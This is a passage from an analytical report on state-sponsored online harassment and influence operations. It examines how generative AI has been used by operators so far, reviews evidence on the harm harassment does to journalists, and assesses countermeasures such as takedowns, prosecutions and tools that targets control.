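A government or its allies could use volunteer apps to distribute AI material to many people. Act.IL, launched in 2017 with support from Israel's strategic affairs ministry, gave pro-Israel volunteers "missions", such as commenting on a particular post or reporting it to the platform. It predated today's language models, and volunteers who copy a comment suggested by such an app all post the same words. A language model could write a different comment for each volunteer. The accounts would be genuine and the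 texts would not match, so platforms would lose the two clues they use most, fake accounts and identical text, and investigators would have to find the app.

The closest published example of an organised effort to equip volunteers is Anthropic's account of the Iranian project Manjanegh, in which activists repackaged the security services' reporting. Anthropic saw staff use Claude to plan the activists' work, but doesn't say that Claude wrote the activists' posts. The argument that states equip volunteers with generative AI therefore rests mostly on how easy it would be, plus a few examples of supporters equipping themselves.

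### Office work

Much of the AI use that developers have described is clerical. With the fake research centre in Latin America, for example, OpenAI mostly saw the Russians write internal reports and seldom saw them create campaign content. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) notes that Iranian propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles. DiResta thinks AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but says it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion.

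Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the US Senate intelligence committee, told Bloomberg that AI can help foreign actors plan operations and identify audiences to target (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). Officials worried that states would use such methods against the November 2026 midterms, but said it wasn't clear in October that they were doing so.

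Recorded Future reached a similar judgement about Iran's whole war effort in the first half of 2026. It found that AI had almost certainly improved Iran's hacking, propaganda and surveillance but had not changed the doctrine behind them, which relies on cheap and deniable ways of hurting stronger enemies. Propaganda improved the most. For example, a network of fake British and Scottish accounts switched to supporting the Iranian regime within 24 hours of the first American and Israeli strikes.

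The International Burke Institute, which is branded as Israeli, shows what a small staff can now put together. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes it as apparently central to a Russian operation. The institute has a website, research papers, a "sovereignty index" that praises Russia, and a list of experts, at least three of whom had never heard of it. The operators promoted it with ChatGPT posts in several languages and told the model to remove any sign that they were Russian. Most of the posts had few views. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and once directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, concludes that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations.

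Much of this evidence comes from AI developers, who can't see what operators do with downloadable models like those behind the agents in the New York Times story. Posting by AI could therefore be much more common than the developers' cases suggest. Their evidence shows that operators use AI for office work, but it doesn't reliably show that this is the main use.

### The forecast from 2023

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early forecast. It drew on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and listed seven changes that language models might bring. The table compares each with what had happened by the end of 2026.

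| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Probably true. Small operators, such as the one in Kenya, now write in bulk, but nobody has counted operators before and after |
| Hired firms become more important | Firms appear in many cases, from Manila to GoLaxy, but they were common before AI |
| Campaigns grow in scale | True of output, as Wack and colleagues found |
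| Existing methods become cheaper | True, and the best supported of the seven |
| New tactics appear, such as one-to-one chatbots | Partly true. Agents now open and run accounts on their own |
| Messages become more credible and persuasive | True in experiments, but much of what operators publish is crude |
| Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Mixed. Wording varies more, but a hosted model gives its developer a record of what operators asked for |

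Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) likewise reports that many researchers had expected AI to produce better and more deceptive campaigns. The report found clear gains only in speed and scale, and describes the result in its subtitle as "AI slop".

Goldstein and colleagues chose to study text, partly because other researchers had already given more attention to images and video. Text spread quickly, but images and video drew some of the biggest audiences. Recorded Future cites an analysis by the security firm Cyabra of 47 fake accounts that posted AI-made scenes of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. They got more than 40 million views. Hundreds of the videos seem to have come from only two or three prompts, so AI made them easier to link to each other. The forecast's table also has no entry for office work such as reports to superiors.

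### What would ten times as many posts achieve?

The Chinese unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and at most 0.3% of them got more than 300 shares or comments. If the unit had used AI to post ten times as much and the rate had stayed the same, at most about 1,500 of its roughly 500,000 posts would have reached that level, and the rest would still have gone nearly unnoticed.

Borrowing a popular account could bring in more views than the unit's 450,000 extra posts. The most popular of the six Rybar-linked tweets, posted from a large account, had over 150,000 views, and the least popular had 57. If each extra post got 57 views, the total would be about 25.7 million. A single account that got 150,000 views per tweet would match that with 171 tweets, or one a day for less than six months. If each extra post got four views, as many as the most popular video against Takaichi on one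 YouTube channel, 12 tweets would be enough.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The success rate stays the same as output grows. It could fall, because platforms would notice and the same few readers would see more of it. It could also rise, if agents tested many versions of a message and repeated the ones that worked, as Schroeder and colleagues expect. A unit that raised its rate from 0.3% to 3% would get 1,500 successes from its original 50,000 posts.
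- Reach depends on followers. The 47 accounts in Cyabra's analysis averaged about 850,000 views each. If they started with few followers, a new account with the right video can sometimes do what a borrowed one does, since apps like TikTok show people videos from accounts they don't follow.
- The popular account keeps its audience after it starts posting propaganda.
- Views are the right measure. For harassment they are not. If all 50,000 posts had been insults aimed at 100 dissidents, each dissident would have received 500, and ten times the output would mean 5,000 each.

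A Clemson University study gives better evidence than one tweet for the value of borrowed accounts. Its researchers, including Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who had earlier studied the IRA's retweets, followed 11 false stories about President Zelensky's supposed luxuries, such as a claim that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 invented each story, placed it online and used social media influencers to introduce it to communities likely to believe it. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used in connection with Zelensky, so the researchers could count posts on X that mentioned both. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted on average for about 8% of all talk about him, Linvill said in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, a Tech Policy Press interview by Jackson and Hendrix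 (2026).

This 8% includes posts that mocked or debunked the story, which count as success only if the aim was to get people talking, as Linvill says it was. The average for everything Storm-1516 tried may also be lower than for these 11 stories, because stories that nobody repeated are less likely to be documented. Even so, 8% is far more than the Chinese unit managed with its 50,000 posts, and the main difference was that real people with real audiences passed the stories on.

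Publishing in outlets that already have readers works better for an influence operation than using the names of respected experts. The Burke Institute used the names of real experts, but those experts never told their own readers about it. A Russian operation in Africa did better by getting African news sites to publish dozens of articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". He claimed a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. One of the operation's own Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none.

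### What still needs real people

The table goes through the six tasks in an attack, using the cases in which AI did at least part of the work.

| Task | What AI can do now | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Read and rank critics' posts in many languages | Deciding whom it is worth the trouble to attack |
| Making the material | Nearly all of it, including forged documents and sexual deepfakes | Getting hold of private facts, such as an address or a personal file |
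| Spreading it | Open fake accounts, post and like | Accounts and news outlets with established audiences |
| Posting the abuse | Write and send as much as the platform lets through | Threats that somebody nearby could carry out |
| Protecting the attackers | Almost nothing | Police, prosecutors and politicians who look away |
| Hiding the sponsor | Invent personas and remove traces of a foreign writer | People with their own motives, who can truthfully say nobody sent them |

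AI can most easily replace the volunteers who file complaints, since they need neither followers nor talent. It already does part of this work, since some of the Chinese operators' fabricated complaints reportedly included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. An AI agent with a thousand accounts could do what the members of the Vietnamese group E47 did, as long as the platform let it keep the accounts. Force 47's members have an advantage in keeping theirs, because their accounts are real and Facebook has not acted against many of them.

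Generative AI is least able to replace volunteers' local knowledge and relationships. Emilia Szmydt was useful in attacks on Polish judges because of what she knew and whom she knew. In China, colleagues and old classmates who report someone's private remarks hear things that no AI agent could. Officials can also deny involvement more easily when the attacker has a personal motive, as a judge's former friend would.

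Real people can be liabilities too. Szmydt told journalists everything, and some of Cyber Front Z's paid staff slipped in comments supporting Ukraine. People can also expect jobs in return or carry on after being ordered to stop. AI agents don't pose these risks, so a government that has been embarrassed by its supporters might accept a less convincing crowd in exchange for one it controls. But that control makes the operation easier to attribute to the government if investigators find out who was running it.

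### Are real crowds worth more or less now?

Schroeder and colleagues argue that as AI-written posts fill social media, readers and ranking systems may rely more on signs such as follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Influencers and politicians would gain influence at ordinary users' expense. A government would then have more reason to cultivate a nationalist blogger with six million followers, and less reason to recruit the blogger's anonymous fans. On the other hand, real crowds should become more valuable as fake ones become easier to produce, because real participation takes more effort.

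People may also start to doubt that any crowd is real. Iranian state media broadcast an AI-generated video of a rally for the regime, but sceptics also dismissed a New York Times photographer's genuine pictures of such gatherings in Tehran as AI, according to Recorded Future. In October 2026 many people on X mistook far-right users they disliked for Russian bots. If everyone assumes that angry strangers are fake, real volunteers become less able to show that "the people" oppose a critic. But they may become more useful for deniability, because a government can blame bots for what its supporters did.

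Generative AI makes volunteers who only add another insult or complaint less useful to a government, because an AI agent can do the same, but it makes those with a large following, access to private information or an address in the target's town more useful. On this reasoning, governments that use AI would rely on fewer real people and treat them better, though the available cases are too few to test this prediction.

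States would depend less on volunteers if AI personas could earn their own followings. The IRA's staff spent more than a year building American personas before using them, and AI agents can spend just as long for much less money. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to settle into communities over long periods, so some fake accounts opened in 2026 might have thousands of genuine followers by 2028. A government with such accounts would no longer need the volunteers' audiences, but it would still need people to show up at targets' homes.

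## What does the harassment do to its targets, and what has been tried against it?

Some researchers count and classify the posts aimed at one person, which shows how much abuse there was and of what kind. Others ask targets how the abuse affected them. The answers can cover fear, silence and offline attacks, but they depend on who takes part and on what they believe the abuse caused. Very few researchers have compared how targets behaved before and after an attack, which is the most direct way to find out whether harassment silences people.

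### Counting the abuse

The most detailed count of abuse concerns Maria Ressa, whose news site Rappler had investigated Duterte's online supporters. For *Maria Ressa* (2021), the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) worked with Rappler and computer scientists at the University of Sheffield to gather 399,131 tweets directed at Ressa between December 2019 and February 2021, and about 56,400 Facebook posts and comments from 2016 onwards. They used software to identify the abuse.

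Almost 60% of the abuse attacked her credibility, for example by calling her the "Queen of Fake News". Over 40% was personal, and 14% of all the abuse was sexist, misogynistic or sexually explicit. On her professional Facebook page, 54% of 9,433 comments were classed as attacks and 4% as supportive, or about 14 attacks for every supportive comment. The attacks include the 15% of comments that accused her of political bias, a complaint people make about many journalists. Without those, the ratio is about ten to one.

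According to the researchers, the software finds only about half of the abusive messages in English. They also could not include messages from Facebook Messenger, where Ressa says she received the worst abuse. The breakdown of Twitter abuse relies on 1,128 highly explicit tweets, less than 0.3% of those collected. The study is therefore better evidence of what the abuse contained than of how much there was.

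ICFJ later studied Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who has criticised Narendra Modi's government. According to The News Minute's *Rana Ayyub is targeted online every 14 seconds, says an ICFJ study*, the researchers analysed nearly 13 million tweets. The rate in the headline is about 6,200 a day. The 500 accounts that sent Ayyub the most abuse formed a dense network, though party supporters can form one without anyone directing them.

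Online abuse of journalists can also increase after a well-known person singles them out. Brookings' *Gender-based online violence spikes after prominent media attacks* looked at tweets about two American journalists. After the commentator Glenn Greenwald targeted Taylor Lorenz in August 2021, tweets mentioning her were 144% more likely to contain harmful speech. The increase was 65% for Virginia Heffernan after Tucker Carlson attacked her on television. Neither man held office, but presidents who name critics on television give their followers the same kind of cue. Some of the increase might have happened anyway if the two commentators were joining quarrels that had already started.

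### What targets report

*Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 70% of 641 women surveyed in 119 countries said they had experienced online violence in their work. The survey, conducted for UN Women between August and November 2025, included journalists, activists and writers. It repeated many questions from a 2020 ICFJ and UNESCO survey of nearly 1,000 journalists, published as *The Chilling* (Posetti, Shabbir and colleagues). A second *Tipping point* brief from the 2025 survey (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 24% said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to the abuse, and 13% said the same of post-traumatic stress disorder.

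Only women journalists can be compared across the two surveys.

| Women journalists who said they had | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced online violence at work | 73% | 75% |
| Censored themselves on social media because of it | 30% | 45% |
| Suffered offline abuse or attacks they linked to it | 20% | 42% |
| Reported an incident to the police | 11% | 22% |
| Taken legal action | 8% | 14% |

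The share who had experienced abuse hardly changed, while the reported consequences grew a lot. Abuse may have become more frequent or more frightening for the women who receive it, or the second survey may have reached women whom it had affected more. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on, so they say the results cannot be generalised. They found the increases in the table's last four rows statistically significant, but significance tests cannot correct for differences in who chose to answer. Of the 1,588 valid responses, they analysed only those from the 874 people, of all genders, who had answered every key question. People with a bad experience to describe may have been more likely to finish.

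"Offline abuse" covers shouting in the street as well as stalking and assault, so the 42% includes more than physical attacks. The women also reported a connection they perceived, and the two briefs do not separate abuse encouraged by a government from other abuse.

Some of the written answers describe the actions of a harassment community. An Indian environmental journalist said that thousands of forwarded WhatsApp messages called her a traitor, and that local right-wing activists then confronted her relatives. She and her colleagues had begun to withdraw from investigative reporting. Another journalist resigned in December 2023 because of the pressure and said she was living on rice porridge. The briefs give no figure for how many women have left the profession.

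ICFJ argues that online abuse helped make Ressa's prosecution possible. The pro-Duterte blogger R. J. Nieto promoted #ArrestMariaRessa in May 2017 while accompanying the president on a state visit to Russia, and police arrested her in February 2019. Her lawyer, Caoilfhionn Gallagher, thinks officials found it easier to bring charges because so many people online hated her. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the order of events. A government that wanted to imprison a journalist could have encouraged the abuse and brought the charges without one affecting the other.

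### Do targets stop posting?

Some targets stop posting. In 2021, ICFJ wrote that Ressa had not posted on her professional Facebook page since early 2019. The South African journalist Rebecca Davis stopped posting on Twitter in 2018 after homophobic and misogynistic abuse, according to Rappler's *Sexualized, silenced, labeled Satan*. But Ressa continued to run Rappler, and ICFJ's researchers wrote of Ayyub that "the more she is attacked, the harder she fights back". Famous cases probably understate how often harassment silences journalists, because those who give up quickly are less likely to be studied.

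*The Chilling* (Wang, Umashankar and colleagues, 2025; not the UNESCO study of the same name) measured how long women journalists waited before posting on Twitter again. A model sorted replies into attacks, support and neutral comments, and agreed with human labels about 82% of the time. The median wait was about 46 hours after posts with no attacking replies, and practically the same when attacks made up less than 20% of replies. When attacks made up more than 80%, journalists typically waited about a day longer.

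The finding is less certain than it looks. One sentence in the paper describes the wait after the most hostile conversations as slightly shorter, which contradicts the rest of the paper. The categories also depend on the proportion of replies that are attacks, so a post whose only reply is an insult counts as highly toxic. A journalist who posts rarely might get few replies and have long gaps between posts for reasons unrelated to abuse. The researchers accept that news events and personal habits could explain part of the difference.

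*Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (2024) found that candidates tended to tweet less the week after they received more misogynistic mentions. But the researchers fitted this trend only to the 19.5% of weeks that departed from a candidate's normal pattern, which they describe as either high in abuse and low in activity or the reverse. If they chose the weeks that way, a downward trend was almost guaranteed.

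Many women targeted by harassment say it made them post less, but data on their behaviour only weakly supports this. Counting posts would also miss the change that matters most to a government, such as a journalist dropping an investigation into the army while tweeting as often as before.

### Removing networks

When a platform removes a troll farm's accounts, the sponsor loses something it paid for. The staff can open new accounts but have to rebuild their audience. Members of a harassment community, by contrast, still know one another after a removal and still dislike the target.

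The best evidence on removing such a community comes from Kiwi Farms, a forum known for doxxing and harassing transgender and disabled people, among others. It has no known link to a state. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, which sent armed officers to the activist's home. The activist campaigned for technology companies to drop the forum, and within weeks several did, including Cloudflare, which had protected it from attacks that flood a website with traffic.

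Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (*No Easy Way Out*, 2023) used the forum's complete record of about 10 million public posts to track what happened. The site went offline several times, and some members moved to Telegram. Users returned once the administrator found other providers, but posts, active users and traffic ended up at about half their earlier level. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members.

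Halving a harassment forum's activity is a real achievement, though the researchers did not measure whether targets received less abuse. The effort also suggests that removal can work fairly well on casual participants, whom governments need in large numbers to make an attack look popular. Organisers are harder to stop, and Vu and colleagues doubt that even court orders against service providers would achieve much unless somebody can arrest or otherwise deter the people who maintain the site. Police are unlikely to do so when the community serves their own government.

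### Rules for real users

Meta intended its rules against brigading and mass reporting to cover abuse by people using their own names. Its takedown reports give the number of accounts removed but don't show whether the targets were harassed less afterwards.

These rules require a platform to recognise that people are working together. Wang, Umashankar and colleagues found that attackers tended to reply quickly to users with similar interests, a pattern they call "implicit coordination", but found no direct evidence of planning. A rule that requires proof of planning would miss these attackers, but dropping that requirement would also catch people who simply agree with each other. Staff in an office leave much clearer evidence of planning, such as a shared internet connection and a rota.

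Platform rules on individual posts have not always protected targets. *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings* (Ferrali and Larreguy, 2024) describes a case in an unnamed authoritarian country where a non-governmental organisation reported posts to Twitter after checking them by hand against the platform's abuse rules. Twitter replied that the posts were not harassment, and all the accounts involved stayed active over the following weeks.

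### Prosecutions and sanctions

More targets are going to the police, with little result. Of the women in the 2025 survey who had reported online violence to the police, only 10% said that prosecutors had brought charges. That is probably about 16 people, so the percentage is imprecise. 27% said the police had been reluctant or had refused to investigate, and 24% felt that officers had blamed them. Fewer than 40% of countries have laws protecting women from cyber harassment or cyberstalking, according to World Bank data cited in Eco-Business' *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020*.

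Cases that reach court tend to involve volunteers before officials, as they did in Argentina and Poland, partly because volunteers post in public and officials don't. Prosecuting volunteers may deter others, but if 5,000 people each post one insult, probably few of them have committed a crime that a court would punish.

With troll farms, by contrast, prosecutors can identify the employer, but the staff are often abroad, like the 34 Chinese police officers whom the United States charged in 2023. Sanctions are meant for such cases because they can freeze a company's foreign assets and stop others from doing business with it. The US Treasury sanctioned the IRA in 2018, but people associated with it were behind Cyber Front Z four years later. Sanctions are even less useful against volunteers, who have no contract to cancel and usually no money abroad.

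### Public exposure

Exposure can end an operation that depends on secrecy. Łukasz Piebiak, the Polish deputy justice minister, resigned within days of Onet's report. Exposure has much less effect on a president who reposts the abuse himself or on volunteers who are proud of taking part.

Exposing an operation can also make things worse for the person who does it. In October 2016 Rappler published a series showing that 26 fake Facebook accounts were influencing nearly three million others. Ressa said that three "super trolls" ran the fake accounts and planted messages in groups to inflame their members, according to The Conversation's *Fighting back against prolific online harassment in the Philippines*. Abuse of Ressa then escalated, and ICFJ found that the largest surge of attacks on her Facebook page came that month.

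Exposing the 26 fake accounts in this case let readers discount them and Facebook remove them. But many of the people in the groups were presumably real, and a report that said they had been manipulated gave them a new reason to be angry with its author. Exposure therefore works better against operations with few real participants, and it is safer if someone other than the target publishes it.

### Helping the target

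Some measures aim to limit the damage attackers can do. PEN America's *Navigating state-sponsored online abuse* advises writers to separate their personal and professional accounts and to secure their data before an attack begins. After the online threats, Rappler increased security for Ressa and its newsroom. These precautions make sense whoever is behind the abuse, so targets don't have to wait to find out. They protect less well against volunteers who already know where the target lives, such as neighbours or former colleagues.

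Moral support can help or harm depending on who sees it. Ferrali and Larreguy analysed a randomised experiment set up by the NGO that reported the posts to Twitter. The NGO identified 391 harassers and 1,020 victims and randomly assigned harasser-victim pairs to three groups. For some pairs, it condemned the harasser and supported the victim in a public post. For others, it sent the victim a similar message privately. The rest received nothing.

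None of this changed the harassers' behaviour. Victims who received private support, a group of just 97 people, became slightly more active (0.09 standard deviations) and gained 1.5% more followers. Those who received public support became slightly less active (0.06 standard deviations), and their followers engaged with them less. Of these changes, only the fall in followers' engagement was statistically significant at the 5% level, though the difference between private and public support was also significant.

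Ferrali and Larreguy think that public support frightened followers by drawing attention to the victim, in a country where people have gone to prison for posts against the regime. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, but the followers' withdrawal lasted longer than the victims', so it was probably not just a reaction to seeing fewer posts from the victims. They contrast this result with an earlier experiment in a democracy, where reporting hateful posts made victims more active. The harassers in the authoritarian country had a median of ten followers and many may have been fake, so the results provide little evidence about whether real volunteers would respond to criticism.

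### The free-expression objection

The main objection to rules against coordinated abuse by real users, which Evelyn Douek raised about Facebook's, is that protest is also coordinated. Suppose a government closes a hospital, and a patients' group asks its 5,000 members to write on the health minister's page that afternoon. The timing, wording and volume of their comments would be very hard to distinguish from those of V_V's attacks on doctors. A platform that removed one set of comments and kept the other would seem to be favoring one cause over the other.

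Researchers have trouble with this distinction too. ICFJ's attack categories include accusations of bias. Wang, Umashankar and colleagues at one point define attackers as people who oppose the journalist's viewpoint. They also found that supporters often became toxic when they answered attackers. A filter that removes toxic posts would therefore also remove some posts defending the target and leave her more isolated.

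Governments can also use rules against abuse to silence critics. In December 2017 a businessman filed a "cyberlibel" complaint over a corruption story published by Rappler, naming Ressa even though she had not written or edited the story. The National Bureau of Investigation rejected the complaint in February 2018 but reversed its decision the next month. In June 2020 a Manila court convicted Ressa, who was herself a target of heavy online abuse, and sentenced her to up to six years. China's 2026 draft law on online violence creates the same danger, because it would apply to critics abroad. Some women in the 2025 survey also worried that people in power could abuse cyber laws.

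One reply is to judge people's conduct towards a target and ignore their opinions. Threatening someone, publishing their home address, knowingly filing false complaints and continuing to contact them after being asked to stop are wrong whatever the cause, and so is organising others to do these things. The patients' group would pass this test, and Force 47 would fail it. A crowd whose members each send one rude but lawful message is harder to judge. There it seems reasonable to consider who the target is, since a minister has to put up with more criticism than a family doctor. Journalists fall somewhere between the two, and powerful people are quick to call themselves victims.

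Platforms can also protect a target without removing anything, by letting her limit who can reply or hide a sudden flood of comments. The attackers would lose access to her but could still post on their own pages. These tools should be more limited for officials, who could misuse them to shut citizens out of government pages.

A third approach restricts officials instead of the crowd, for example by punishing those who leak personal files or spend public money on trolls. Such rules affect few people and leave presidents free to criticise journalists. But they need prosecutors willing to investigate their own government, and in Poland that happened only after an election.

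The test of conduct addresses the worry about protest well, but it addresses the worry about governments much less well, because a state that steers harassers may also control the regulator or court that applies the test. Relying on platforms instead does not fully solve this problem, because governments can pressure them too. Vietnam slowed Facebook's servers until the company agreed to censor more. In such countries, tools that targets control themselves are the safest of these measures, though they cannot prevent a visit from the police.
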